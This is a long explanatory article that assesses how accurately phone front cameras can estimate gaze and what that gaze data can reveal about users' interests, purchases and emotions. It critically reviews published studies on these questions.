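# Privacy risks of camera-based gaze estimation on phones: what gaze data reveals about users and bystanders

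## How does a phone work out where someone is looking?

Gaze estimation uses camera images to compute where a person is looking. A phone can do this by processing images from its front-facing camera with a neural network, a program trained on examples. The result is a stream of positions on the screen. Scientists use this data to study attention and reading, and people who have trouble using their hands can use it to control a phone. Apple has built a version of this control into iPhones and iPads as an accessibility feature.

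Privacy researchers worry about the same gaze data. Psychologists and doctors have studied eye movements for decades because they reflect what goes on in the mind and brain, and a phone that records them might reveal interests, moods or illnesses that its owner never meant to share. But most of the older research used dedicated eye trackers, which light the eye with infrared and measure it more precisely than a phone camera does. Whether the findings apply to phones depends heavily on how well a phone can measure the eye.

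### From camera frame to screen position

The phone's camera first takes a colour picture of whatever is in front of it. Software finds a face in the picture, marks the position of its eyes, nose, mouth and chin, and cuts out a patch containing the face, the eyes or both. In *An End-to-End Review of Gaze Estimation and its Interactive Applications*, Lei, He and colleagues (2023) call this stage pre-processing. They add that many systems also rotate and shift the picture into a standard position, because a tilted head changes how the eyes look.

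The patches go into the neural network. To train it, researchers need many pictures of people whose point of gaze they already know. The best-known collection is GazeCapture, from 2016, with about 2.5 million images of nearly 1,500 people. Participants followed a dot on the screen of a phone or tablet with their eyes. Just before the dot moved, a small letter L or R flashed for a twentieth of a second, and they had to tap the matching side of the screen, which is hard to do without looking at the dot. Training adjusts the network until its output falls as close to the dots as possible.

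*Accelerating eye movement research via accurate and affordable smartphone eye tracking* (Valliappan, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google network small enough to run on a phone without sending pictures anywhere. It has about 170,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 8 million in the earlier network that GazeCapture's makers built. It takes in only the eye regions of the frame and the positions of the eye corners, which indicate where the eyes sit in the picture. Three layers of filters pick out visual patterns in the eyes, and further layers combine these with the corner positions to estimate the point on the screen where the person is looking.

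The raw output is a series of estimated gaze positions. The eye rests on one place for a moment (a fixation), then jumps to the next (a saccade), three or four times a second. To recover this pattern, software groups successive positions that lie close together into one fixation and treats a large, quick change in position as a saccade. Google's team recorded 30 frames a second, so a quarter-second fixation gives seven or eight positions. The result is a log of what someone looked at, in what order and for how long.

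Gaze estimation involves three kinds of data, each with a different risk. The full frame shows the user's face, the room behind it and any bystanders, meaning other people in the front camera's view. Eye images leave out the room and most of the face but keep the iris, the eyelids, the surrounding skin and the corneal reflection, a small mirror image of the surroundings on the surface of the eye. Gaze data are time-stamped positions with no image. An hour of gaze data contains 108,000 positions at 30 a second and takes up far less space than an hour of video. Much of the data's meaning depends on what was on the screen at the time, which the app's maker usually has on record.

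So a company could truthfully say that it keeps no photographs of its users and still hold a detailed log of where they looked. Stored camera frames expose faces and rooms even if nobody computes a gaze position from them.

### Calibration and accuracy

People's eyes differ in ways that a photograph does not show, so the estimates of a network trained on other people tend to be off by a fairly steady amount in some direction. Calibration corrects this, usually by having the user look at a series of dots. The software compares its estimates with the dots' true positions and adjusts them for that person.

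Researchers report accuracy as the average distance on the screen between the estimated point and the true one. The original GazeCapture network, iTracker, had an error of 1.71 cm on phones without calibration and 1.34 cm after calibration with 13 dots, according to the comparison of methods that Hurtubise-Martin, Fass and colleagues (2026), in *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus*, compiled. Because the same distance on the screen matters less when the screen is far away, eye-movement researchers prefer to state errors as a visual angle:

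angle = arctan(error ÷ viewing distance)

At 30 cm, a plausible distance for a phone, 1.71 cm comes to about 3.3 degrees and 1.34 cm to about 2.6.

Google's 2020 result was far better. In a test with 26 people, the average error was 1.92 cm before calibration and 0.46 cm, or about 0.9 degrees at 30 cm, after a calibration that took less than thirty seconds. Individual errors ranged from 0.23 cm to 0.75 cm. Most of the gain came from calibrating well and from good conditions, with the phone on a stand 25 to 40 cm away and people facing it squarely. When Valliappan and colleagues gave the older iTracker design the same calibration, its error was 0.73 cm.

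The same team also compared the phone with a pair of tracking glasses that have four infrared cameras near the eyes. With 13 people, the phone's error was 0.42 cm on a stand and 0.50 cm in the hand, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 cm for the glasses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test was small, and participants looked at dots while facing the phone, but it suggests that a phone can sometimes locate a steady gaze as well as equipment that costs a hundred times more.

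On a typical phone, lines of text are very roughly 0.4 cm apart, a medium-length word is a bit under a centimetre wide, and a social media post fills between a third of the screen and all of it. An error of 1.71 cm therefore spans about four lines, so the software can tell which post someone is looking at, except near the border between two posts, but not which line. With an error of 0.46 cm, it can pick out a button, a thumbnail or a short paragraph. It can locate the line someone is reading only to within about one line either way, and it will identify the right word some of the time. This accuracy was enough for Google's team to detect when readers had difficulty with a text. Averaging the positions within a fixation reduces random scatter but not a steady offset, so more frames alone will not let a tracker that can only distinguish posts identify single words.

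### What happens when people move

Few people hold a phone in a fixed position. In *Pose-Robust Calibration Strategy for Point-of-Gaze Estimation on Mobile Phones*, Zhao, Zeng and Shan (2025) measured how this affects accuracy. They recorded 32 students in 12 combinations of body position and phone orientation, trained two networks on 27 of the students and tested them on the other five. The better network had an error of 2.54 cm without calibration. Calibrating it with nine dots in one pose cut the error to 1.42 cm in that pose, but the error in the other poses was still 2.45 cm, almost the same as without calibration.

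Some forms of calibration made the estimates worse. When the researchers left the network unchanged and fitted a separate statistical correction (support vector regression) to its output features, the average error across poses was about 8 cm or more, which is wider than most phones. Google's system also fits a regression on top of its network, though it adjusts the network as well. Its 0.46 cm error may therefore be much less robust than it looks.

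Zhao and colleagues address this by having people move the phone around while they look at each calibration dot. With six dots, this reduced the better network's error on recordings of a moving phone from 1.52 to 1.10 cm. The 1.10 cm figure probably understates the error, because the test frames came from the same recordings as the calibration frames. The test also included only five people.

Another approach is to recalibrate whenever the user's posture changes. *MAC-Gaze* (Lei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the phone's motion sensors to detect these changes. On recordings of people sitting, standing, lying and walking, the error was 2.81 cm with a single calibration and 1.92 cm with repeated calibration. Google's network had the same 1.92 cm error without calibration when the phone was on a stand.

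People don't want to stare at calibration dots every time they change position, so researchers have looked for ways to calibrate during normal use. One obvious source is ordinary taps. People usually look at what they are about to touch, so the position of a tap is a reasonable estimate of where they are looking, and the camera frame from that moment becomes a new calibration example. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Smartphone Eye Tracking with Cursor-Based Interactive Implicit Calibration*, cite earlier systems that used touches in this way. Their own system places a cursor where a neural network estimates the user is looking. The user drags the cursor to the target with a thumb, then lifts the thumb to click. A second network picks out the moments when the cursor was probably close to the true gaze, and the system retrains on those. On recorded data, the error fell to 1.60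 cm. In live use it was 2.57 cm, half of what it was without the retraining.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GazeSwipe*, used a similar thumb-steered cursor with a lighter correction that leaves the network alone. Each time the user lets go, the software stores the offset between the release point and the estimated gaze. It then corrects new estimates with a weighted sum of the stored offsets:

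corrected position = estimate + Σ wᵢ × (release pointᵢ − estimateᵢ)

In the better version, the weights *w* are larger for offsets recorded when the head was at a similar angle. Among 15 people, this version was clearly more accurate on phones than no calibration. It also had a lower average error than a standard nine-dot calibration, though on phones that difference was not statistically significant. However, the researchers measured error against the release point itself, so the result assumes that people were looking at the cursor when they let go.

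Cai and colleagues call their method "user-unaware", which matters more for privacy than its error in centimetres. An app that calibrates from touches would not show the calibration dots that make eye tracking fairly obvious to the user. In both of the 2025 systems, however, the user sees a gaze cursor and steers it deliberately, which yields cleaner examples than normal tapping would. Neither experiment measures how accurate a hidden version would be if it learned only from ordinary taps.

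Better cameras may also make gaze estimates more accurate. *HiFiGaze* (Kim, Mollyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the reflection of the phone's screen in the user's eye, which the sharpest front cameras can now capture. Because the software has a copy of what the screen is displaying, it can find the reflection, whose position and size in the eye indicate where the person is looking. This reduced error modestly compared with an ordinary network, by 18% according to the project page or about 8% according to the abstract posted in March 2026. Moving the camera to the bottom of the device reduced error by a further 10 to 20%.

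The table compares the main phone results. All the angles assume a distance of 30 cm so that the rows are comparable, and the last column is a rough judgement based on the text and post sizes given above.

| Test | Mean error | Angle at 30 cm | What it can usually tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTracker, no calibration | 1.71 cm | 3.3° | Posts |
| iTracker, 13 calibration dots | 1.34 cm | 2.6° | Posts, large pictures |
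| Valliappan and colleagues, calibrated, phone on a stand | 0.46 cm | 0.9° | Buttons, short paragraphs, sometimes a line |
| Zhao and colleagues, nine dots in one pose, tested in other poses | 2.45 cm | 4.7° | Large posts |
| Lei and colleagues (2025), one calibration, several postures | 2.81 cm | 5.4° | Large posts, or top from bottom of the screen |
| Lei and colleagues (2025), repeated calibration | 1.92 cm | 3.7° | Posts |
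| Liu and colleagues, live use with thumb-steered cursor | 2.57 cm | 4.9° | Large posts |

The newer errors are mostly larger than the 2020 figure because the newer tests are harder. Based on this work, the error is likely to be one to three centimetres for someone who moves about normally, but it can be as low as half a centimetre for a cooperative person who sits still.

### What a phone measures poorly

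All of these figures assume that the camera can see the eyes, and often it can't. In 2018, Khamis, Baier and colleagues reported in *Understanding Face and Eye Visibility in Front-Facing Cameras of Smartphones* on 11 Android users whose phones took photos through the front camera during two weeks of everyday use. In the 25,726 photos that participants agreed to share, the whole face was visible 29% of the time and both eyes 48% of the time, while another 29% of photos showed no face. (The 48% includes the whole-face photos, although the paper's introduction implies otherwise.) Both eyes were visible in 54% of the photos taken while people were using an app.

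The face-detection software that Khamis and colleagues tried did worse than human viewers. It found a face in only a third of the photos, and it missed one in four even when the whole face was in view. Software and cameras have very likely improved since then, but better software cannot recover an eye that is outside the picture. Eleven people are too few for precise percentages, but it seems safe to say that a phone gets gaze data in stretches with long gaps between them, and that systems that need only the eyes will have fewer gaps than systems that need a full face.

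The camera's frame rate is a second limit. A saccade lasts roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, the camera catches it in one to three frames, and the GazeSwipe software, which ran at 10 to 15 frames a second, could miss it. A laboratory infrared tracker that samples 2,000 times a second gets 60 to 160 measurements of it. A phone therefore can't measure most things that depend on the speed or exact path of a saccade. Timing is less of a problem when researchers can average over many trials. Google's team found that people took an average of 210 milliseconds to start moving their eyes towards a new target, in line with the 200 to 250 that laboratories find.

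Small eye movements are also lost in the noise. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026), a large validation of webcam tracking, found that successive estimates lay about 1.3 cm apart even while people were looking at a single dot. The study used webcams, not phones, and a smoothing filter can hide much of the jitter. But a reader's jump from one word to the next on a phone covers about a centimetre, so with that much scatter the software could hardly tell the jump from a fixation.

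Many laboratory studies use pupil size as a sign of mental effort or arousal. The phone networks described here output a position but not pupil size, so an app would have to analyse the eye image separately to measure it. This is difficult because in ordinary light the pupil of a brown eye barely stands out from the iris, and with the phone 25 to 40 cm away, the eye takes up a small part of the frame. Infrared light makes the pupil's edge much clearer, and the cameras in tracking glasses sit only 5 to 10 cm from the eye. Many phones, including the iPhone, also have an infrared camera, but Lei and colleagues found in their 2023 review that most gaze estimation on mobile devices uses the colour camera. Laboratory findings based on pupil size therefore need to be tested on phones before anyone applies them to phones.

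### The claim about what gaze reveals

The broadest statement of the privacy concern is a 2020 review by Kröger and colleagues. They draw on studies, patents and products from many fields and conclude that eye-tracking data may reveal a person's identity, age, gender, ethnic background, personality, skills, preferences, emotions and mental workload. It may also reveal sleepiness, intoxication, drug habits, and physical and mental illness.

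The review also argues that people cannot fully protect themselves by being careful about where they look. Pupils widen, eyes tremble and blink, and a sudden movement on the screen draws a glance, all without the person deciding to do so. People can deliberately control their gaze for a while, but doing so is tiring and may itself leave a recognisable pattern.

This argument seems right about eyes, but only part of it applies to phones. Tremor is far too small and fast for a front camera to detect, and whether the camera can measure the pupil is doubtful for the reasons above. But even a mediocre tracker can record an involuntary glance once the eye has landed on something. Blinks also last long enough to detect, although an app would have to read them from the eye images because they do not appear in a list of screen positions. The review uses the term "eye-tracking data" quite broadly,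 to include iris texture and the wrinkles around the eye. Both are properties of pictures, so some items on its list have little bearing on gaze data in the narrower sense.

Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods they cite have only been tested in laboratories, and that the same eye reaction can have different causes. A long look at a face, for example, might mean attraction, dislike or confusion. But they argue that large companies have more data, money and expertise than academic teams, so published results may understate what is possible. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the same argument would support almost any claim about almost any sensor. It is better to assess each trait separately, by looking at how well anyone has inferred it and with what equipment.

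Chance level in those experiments is the score that guessing would get. If a program has to sort people into three equally large groups, guessing is right a third of the time, so 40% accuracy is much less impressive than it would be with ten groups. Accuracy alone is misleading when the groups are unequal, as they often are. If 80 of 100 people are alert and 20 are tired, a program that labels everyone alert is right 80% of the time but detects none of the tired people.

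Macro F1 guards against this. For each group, precision is the share of the program's "tired" labels (say) that are correct, and recall is the share of tired people whom it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. In the example, the scores are 0.89 for "alert" and 0 for "tired", so macro F1 is about 0.44, low enough to reveal the trick. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing among three equal groups scores about 0.33.

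The last term is the unseen-person test, in which nobody whose data trained the model appears in the test data. Without this rule, a model can score well by recognising individuals. If recordings of one anxious person appear in both the training and test data, the model may match that person's eye movements and repeat the label "anxious" without having found anything that anxious people share. The score on unseen people is the relevant one for an app that profiles strangers, because such an app starts with no labels for them. An app that has tracked the same user for months, and has some facts about that user from other sources, can profile them more accurately than the unseen-person test suggests.

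## Does gaze show what someone is interested in or intends to do?

If a phone records that someone's gaze rested on an advertisement for four seconds, that is close to a direct measurement of what they looked at. An analyst who concludes that the person liked the product is also relying on a theory of why people look at things, and predicting that they will buy it adds a forecast to that theory.

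### What someone looked at

A phone that can locate gaze to within a centimetre or two can usually identify which post or large picture someone is looking at. It is easier to detect whether they are looking at the phone at all. *Accurate and Robust Eye Contact Detection During Everyday Mobile Device Interactions* (Bâce, Staal and Bulling, 2019) describes software that detects this with an ordinary front camera. The software takes the largest face in the frame, estimates the direction of gaze and calculates where the line of sight crosses the plane of the camera. Over many frames the crossing points form clusters, one for each thing the person tends to look at, and the software treats the cluster nearest the camera as the phone. A classifier trained on those clusters then sorts new frames by whether the person is looking at the phone. The output can show how often someone glances at the phone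 and for how long, but not which item on the screen they look at.

The same researchers later collected a much larger set of recordings, described in *Quantification of Users' Visual Attention During Everyday Mobile Device Interactions* (2020). The front cameras of 32 people's devices filmed them during their normal routines for more than two weeks. The resulting dataset, Everyday Mobile Visual Attention, contains about 472 hours of video snippets, or nearly 15 hours per person, along with logs of app use, interactions with the device and sensor readings.

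The recordings by Bâce and colleagues show that a phone can collect weeks of video of its owner in daily life, matched to a record of what they were doing at the time. Anyone who kept such material could run a better gaze estimator on it years later. Bâce and colleagues used the recordings to study how attention to the phone varies between people, apps and situations, so the dataset is not evidence that such video reveals what people like.

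### From looking time to liking

To turn a gaze log into a guess about preferences, software draws a box around each item on the screen and assigns every gaze position to a box. It adds up the time spent in each box, called the dwell time, and counts how often the gaze left and came back. Researchers collect these numbers from people who also state which items they like, then fit a model to both. A very simple one would be:

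score = a + b × dwell time + c × number of visits

Fitting the model means choosing a, b and c so that liked items tend to score higher than the rest. The model can also use the order of fixations. If someone looks at item A, then B, then A again, the software records the sequence ABA, and a model can learn which sequences usually end in a choice of A.

Most experiments below report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly picked liked item higher than a randomly picked item from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

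Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Measuring and Inferring User Interest from Gaze*, tested whether gaze tracked with a phone's front camera could show what interests a user. The 36 participants calibrated the tracker with 13 dots, which took about ten seconds, then browsed two-column pages of games in the Google Play store and marked the ones that interested them. On average, they looked at those games for 2.05 seconds each and at the others for 1.21 seconds. The best of three models that used gaze features alone reached an AUC of 0.77.

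The paper's headline figure is higher, at 0.90, but the model behind it also used participants' own ratings of whole categories, so the paper's description of it as purely attention-based isn't quite right. Those ratings alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Without them, the best model combined gaze, scrolling and the item's position on the page, and scored 0.83. A fairer summary of what attention revealed is therefore 0.77 to 0.83. This range comes from a simplified laboratory session in which people did not browse and tap as freely as they would at home.

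Dedicated eye trackers give similar scores. In *Predicting Product Preferences on Retailers' Web Shops through Measurement of Gaze*, van Loon, Hermsen and Naber (2022) showed 61 people pictures of 60 web shops on a laptop with an infrared tracker. Each picture contained five products, and participants then said which one they preferred. They had looked at the preferred product about ten times, for a total of 3.9 seconds, compared with about seven times and 2.2 seconds for each of the others. Predicting the preferred product from total looking time alone gave an AUC of 0.75. Adding the number of looks and their typical length raised it to 0.81.

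Pupil size, which phones measure poorly, then added only 0.01, so an app could ignore it with almost no loss of accuracy here. The tracker also took only 30 measurements a second, the same rate as Google's phone system. However, van Loon and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant, using that participant's stated preferences. The 0.81 therefore applies to someone whose tastes are already partly known, and is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a stranger.

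*Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks much stronger. It used older laboratory recordings of 12 people who each saw 60 pairs of computer-generated faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Its model ranked 144 test trials by how likely the viewer was to have chosen the face on a given side. The viewer had chosen that face in 65 of the 70 top-ranked trials (93%), compared with about 49% expected by chance.

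An app probably wouldn't reach 93% accuracy. The researchers split the data by trial, not by person, so the model was almost certainly trained on other choices by the same 12 people. It also had only two options to choose between. One of its five inputs was how long the viewer looked at each face in the last 200 milliseconds of the trial. People's gaze tends to drift towards the option they are about to pick, an effect called the gaze cascade, so the model was partly detecting a decision the viewer had mostly made. The paper's main contribution, an elaborate method for combining models, got 65 answers right, compared with 63 for the best single models.

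The order of fixations seems to help predict choices in some settings. Behe and Huddleston tested every possible sequence of three fixations as a predictor of which plant people would choose from a display. For the more complex displays, predictions improved when the sequences included gaze aversion. For some simpler displays, predictions improved with information about the shopper, such as their expertise and which plants they had bought before. A company that holds a shopper's purchase history already has this kind of information without using a camera.

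### Why a long look can mislead

People look longer at large, colourful and well-placed things, whether or not they want them. In the Play Store experiment, participants favoured the left-hand column regardless of what was in it. Text takes time to read, so a wordy post will collect more dwell time than a picture with a short caption. An app with many users can correct for much of this by comparing each person with everyone else who saw the same item:

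excess dwell = this person's dwell time − average dwell time of other viewers

The correction removes the pull of a bright picture or a long paragraph. It does not tell the app why this particular person lingered.

People may also look at something for a long time because they dislike it or find it confusing. Van Loon and colleagues cite experiments in which more attention to an unpleasant option made people less likely to choose it, the reverse of what happens with attractive options. Google's phone tracker could detect when readers had difficulty with a text, and *STARE* (Unger, Tuzhilin and Wedel, 2025) describes an earlier neural network that uses raw gaze data to predict whether a person working on a task is confused. A four-second look at the price of a subscription could mean that the viewer is tempted, annoyed or unable to work out what it costs.

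It is also unclear whether people look longer at what they already prefer or come to prefer what they look at. In some of the experiments that van Loon and colleagues review, researchers manipulated how long people looked at an option, and people chose it more often when they looked at it for longer. So looking may help create the preference, which would explain some of the link between the two. This hardly weakens an advertiser's ability to predict choices from gaze, but a long look need not reveal a taste the person already had.

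To tell liking from disliking, an app needs a signal other than gaze, such as a purchase, a tap on "hide this post" or a facial expression. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (Bishay, Page and colleagues, 2025) says that big brands recruit viewers online and use their facial responses to judge how much people like a new advertisement and whether they intend to buy. Reading facial responses requires the camera images, which gaze data do not include.

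### What someone will do next

Predicting a purchase is harder than detecting interest, partly because people buy few of the things that interest them. The best recent attempt is STARE, a system by Unger and colleagues. It replaces each fixation with a code for the product or region it landed on, and a neural network then predicts the choice from the viewing session's sequence of codes. The team tested it on two sets of recordings from infrared trackers.

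In one, 163 people looked at digital supermarket shelves with 244 different products and could pick as many as they liked. STARE's AUC for whether someone had picked a given product was 0.62, not far above guessing. In the other, 112 people chose one of four computers on a comparison page, and the AUC was 0.78. With only four options, each gets a good deal of attention and the differences are easier to see. The supermarket task would also be hard to do on a phone because the average shelf had 113 marked regions. On a phone-sized picture, each would cover about one square centimetre, smaller than the error of most phone trackers.

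Supermarket-shelf figures from Unger and colleagues suggest that gaze gives a weak hint about a purchase after ten seconds and practically none before five. Their system's predictions were 53% accurate after five seconds and 63% after ten, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using the first tenth of each person's fixations, accuracy was 35%, which they call relatively strong even though it is below chance. These figures don't give much support to their conclusion that the system predicts choices accurately within five to ten seconds, well before people decide.

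Early predictions can be more accurate when the choice is simpler. Van Loon and colleagues describe a simulated sandwich shop in which a model used gaze to predict the next ingredient about 1.8 seconds before the customer named it. That is long enough for an app to rearrange the screen or show a discount, but the prediction covers only the customer's next action, not purchases days later.

Gaze may be more useful for checking what people say they will buy. Shoppers usually overstate their intentions, which makes surveys unreliable. *When the eyes say buy* (Imai, Kang and Camerer, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which people looked longer at both the price and the picture before a real decision to buy than before a real decision not to. Gaze data from hypothetical choices also improved predictions of actual purchases.

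Psychologists have long argued about whether eye movements reveal what task a person is doing. The idea goes back to Alfred Yarbus, who reported in 1967 that one observer's eye movements over a picture changed dramatically with the question the observer was trying to answer. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested this in *Reconsidering Yarbus* (2012). Their participants looked at photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks. From the eye movements, a classifier could identify the photograph and the person viewing it better than chance, but it could not identify the task. Human judges could not identify the task either.

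Borji and Itti replied with *Defending Yarbus* (2014). They reanalysed the same recordings with a different type of classifier and identified the task 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They then ran a new experiment with 21 people and seven of Yarbus's questions, and got 24% against a chance level of 14%. Both results were statistically significant, so gaze does seem to carry some information about the task. But most of the predictions were wrong, even with laboratory equipment. An app also rarely needs gaze to infer the task, since it can use the open screen and what the person has just typed into the search box.

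None of these choice and task experiments used a phone's camera. The Play Store study did, but it measured the interest people reported, not what they later downloaded.

### What gaze adds to scrolling and taps

Apps already record which posts are on screen, how long they stay there, and what people tap. The added privacy risk of gaze data depends on how much more they reveal than those logs.

Li and colleagues compared models trained on how long each game was visible on the screen, which an app can work out from scrolling, with models that also had gaze data. Adding gaze to scrolling and page position raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81 with one type of model and from 0.66 to 0.83 with another. They also used the signals to rank the games on each page by likely interest. For the top three places, gaze alone scored 0.41 and scrolling alone scored 0.26, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Here the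 team held out random page visits for testing, so the same person's other visits may have been in the training data.

Some of that gain came from the two-column layout, because scrolling shows which rows are visible but not whether the person is looking left or right. Scrolling is a better signal in a single column. Li and colleagues report that *Towards better measurement of attention and satisfaction in mobile search* (Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) found a strong correlation between how long a search result was visible and how long people looked at it. Taps can miss interest for a different reason. Lagun and colleagues point out that a search page often answers a simple question directly, such as one about the weather, so a satisfied user has no reason to tap anything.

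Gaze would make a difference if, for example, three posts were on screen together for ten seconds and the user neither scrolled nor tapped.

| Post | Time visible | Gaze time | Separate looks | Taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 10 s | 2.0 s | 1 | 0 |
| Advert for running shoes | 10 s | 1.5 s | 1 | 0 |
| Advert for debt advice | 10 s | 5.0 s | 3 | 0 |

The camera could not find the eyes for the remaining 1.5 seconds. The ordinary log, which has no gaze data, has three identical rows. With gaze data, the advertiser learns that the user spent 59% of the measured looking time on the debt advert and looked back at it twice. A phone could get these figures roughly right even if its gaze estimates were off by one to two centimetres.

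The advertiser still doesn't know whether the user is in debt. The user might have a relative in trouble, work for a bank, or have been trying to read the small print. If the model performed about as well as in the Play Store result, with an AUC of around 0.8, it would rank another item above a liked one about one time in five. One glance is therefore poor evidence. But the app can show another debt advert tomorrow, with a different picture and in a different position, and see whether the same thing happens. Twenty such tests would mostly rule out innocent explanations that depend on a particular picture or layout, without the user ever tapping on anything to do with debt.

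If each post in the example filled the whole screen, as short videos do, the time before the next swipe would show most of what gaze shows. If the user had tapped the debt advert, gaze would add little about that advert, but it would still help to rank the other two.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a phone's gaze data adds to an app's usual history of taps, likes and purchases. The Play Store models used no click information. Researchers could make a related comparison for desktop search with *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025), which contains both mouse and eye recordings, but a phone has no mouse pointer to track. Gaze data could well add little for heavy users of an app, and more for new users and for subjects that people avoid tapping on.

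### Sexual and political interests

Sexual interest has the longer research record of the two. In their 2020 review, Kröger and colleagues cite studies that used gaze and pupil size to measure sexual arousal and to study preferences for particular age groups, body shapes and body parts. They also cite differences in how men and women look at sexual images. This is reasonable evidence that gaze reveals something about sexual interest in the laboratory, where researchers choose the pictures and use a good tracker.

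The pupil-based methods in this research are unlikely to transfer to phones, but those based on looking time could. A person in a full-screen photograph is large enough for a calibrated phone to detect when the user is looking at them, and a feed can easily show two people side by side. Inferring attraction from longer looking has the same weaknesses as inferring interest in a product, and a wrong guess is much more harmful. None of the phone-camera experiments described here tested this inference.

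Ma, Sim and colleagues (2015), in *Eye-2-I*, made a much broader claim about what gaze reveals. They used an infrared tracker to record 51 people watching four videos of about ten minutes each, then tried to infer 37 attributes. These included 26 topics of interest, from cars to beauty products, along with demographic traits, personality types and whether the person was religious. The topics did not have to appear in the video. Average accuracy was 89% for the video that gave the best results.

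Ma and colleagues compared that average with a chance level of 50%, which is too low because more than 90% of the participants gave the same answer on some topics. Always guessing the more common answer is a fairer baseline. The gaze model beat that baseline for every attribute in at least one of the four videos. But picking the best of four after seeing the results makes the model look better, and with 51 people a few lucky guesses noticeably change the accuracy. The model also needed labelled recordings of other people watching the same video. The researchers say that the sample is too small to show that the method works for people in general. The result for religion, where always guessing "religious" would have been right 67% of the time, is best read as a reason to run a larger study.

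The evidence is weaker still for political views, which are included in neither Ma and colleagues' attributes nor the categories in Kröger and colleagues' review. An app could detect that someone spends a long time on political posts, since this only requires knowing which post they looked at. But dwell time doesn't show which side they are on, because it looks the same whether a post infuriates them or they agree with it. The accounts someone follows and the posts they share would probably reveal more about their politics than their gaze would.

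## Can a phone read emotions, tiredness or illness from the eyes?

Software has to infer emotions, tiredness and illness from how the eyes behave. It may use how long they rest on things, how often they blink or how wide the pupils are. To guess someone's interests, it mostly needs to know which item they looked at.

### Emotion

Pupils widen with arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with fear, anger or delight. Emotions can also change how often people blink, where they look in a scene, and how they hold their brows and eyelids. A phone can roughly track the pattern of fixations, and its camera can capture blinks and the face around the eyes when they are in view. It can't reliably measure pupil size or the tiny eye movements during a fixation.

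Researchers also need to know what a person really felt, and no instrument measures that directly. Some datasets use the emotion that an actor was told to portray. Others use the emotion that a film clip was meant to produce, whether or not the viewer felt it. Many studies ask people what they felt, which is probably the best option, though people are not always good at describing their feelings. An accuracy of 80% means something different in each case. Software that recognises an actor's angry face may do badly on someone who is quietly angry.

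In *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025), Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues asked 73 people to watch 84 short clips of actors speaking with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no emotion. A dedicated eye tracker recorded the viewers' eyes 150 times a second. After each clip, the viewers rated how positive and how excited the actor seemed, then rated their own feelings the same way. The researchers sorted each rating into low, medium or high and trained a neural network to predict these levels.

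With eye data alone, or with eye data plus readings of the room's light and temperature, the network's macro F1 was between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the rating. Guessing would score about 0.33, so the network had learned almost nothing useful, even though its data included pupil size and detailed saccade measurements and it was not tested on people absent from its training data.

Smart glasses have done better at reading emotions. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes glasses with cameras that record the eye's small jerks, slow drifts and tremor during a fixation, then send the video to a phone for analysis. In a test with 60 volunteers, the system reached an F1 score of 83.6% on people it hadn't been trained on, after adapting to each one using a few labelled examples. These tiny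 movements were far more informative than ordinary gaze measures. That is reassuring for phone users, because a phone records only the ordinary measures.

Shen and colleagues describe their method as privacy-preserving because it analyses eye movements without recording facial expressions or the surroundings. They also point out that people can fake a facial expression but cannot control these movements. That seems to undermine the privacy claim, because a system that reads feelings people can't hide is a serious privacy threat even if it never stores a picture of a face.

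Other results from glasses are more modest. In *egoEMOTION* (2025), pupil size alone scored an average of 0.34 across nine emotions in one of the sessions, where 1 is perfect. Combining all the signals, including heart activity, breathing and skin response, raised this to 0.40. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that adapts to its wearer, then classifies images of part of their face into seven expressions. Fifteen people used it for three days, and its results matched an average of 73.0% of their occasional reports of how they felt. This test was closer to daily life than rating film clips in a laboratory, but a few reports a day from 15 people is a small amount of data.

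A phone's front camera can capture much the same part of the face while someone uses the phone. If phones do come to recognise emotions reliably, they will probably rely more on the face than on where the person is looking. But none of these experiments tested a phone's front camera, so their scores show what might be possible, not what an app can do now.

### One reaction, many causes

A pupil may widen because someone is interested, in pain or concentrating hard, or because the room has got darker. Even if anger reliably widens the pupil, a wide pupil is weak evidence of anger as long as other causes are common. Shen and colleagues raise the same problem with ordinary gaze measures, which they say depend heavily on the task, the lighting and mental effort.

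The usual reply is that an app can use more data than a single reaction. It can log what the screen showed and how bright it was, and it can record the same person hundreds of times. If someone's pupils widen at photographs of one person but not at equally dark photographs of other people, lighting is an unlikely explanation.

Seikavandi and colleagues also gave their models a label for the emotion the actor was portraying, so their experiment can be used to test the part about context. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

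| Rating to predict | Eye data | Clip label | Eye data and clip label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive the actor seemed | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| How excited the actor seemed | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| How positive the viewer felt | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| How excited the viewer felt | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Context helped, but nearly all of the improvement came from the label. Adding eye data to the label raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04, and that gain may not come from the eye data, because the researchers used a simpler type of model for the label alone. An app that has just played a sad video can guess that the viewer feels sad without using the camera.

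Adding the viewers' personality scores to the eye data helped more with one of the ratings, how excited viewers felt, where macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.52. But five personality scores are nearly enough to tell 73 people apart, so the network may have learned how each person tends to fill in the form. The researchers added random noise to the scores to make this harder, but only a test on people the network hadn't seen would have shown whether it worked.

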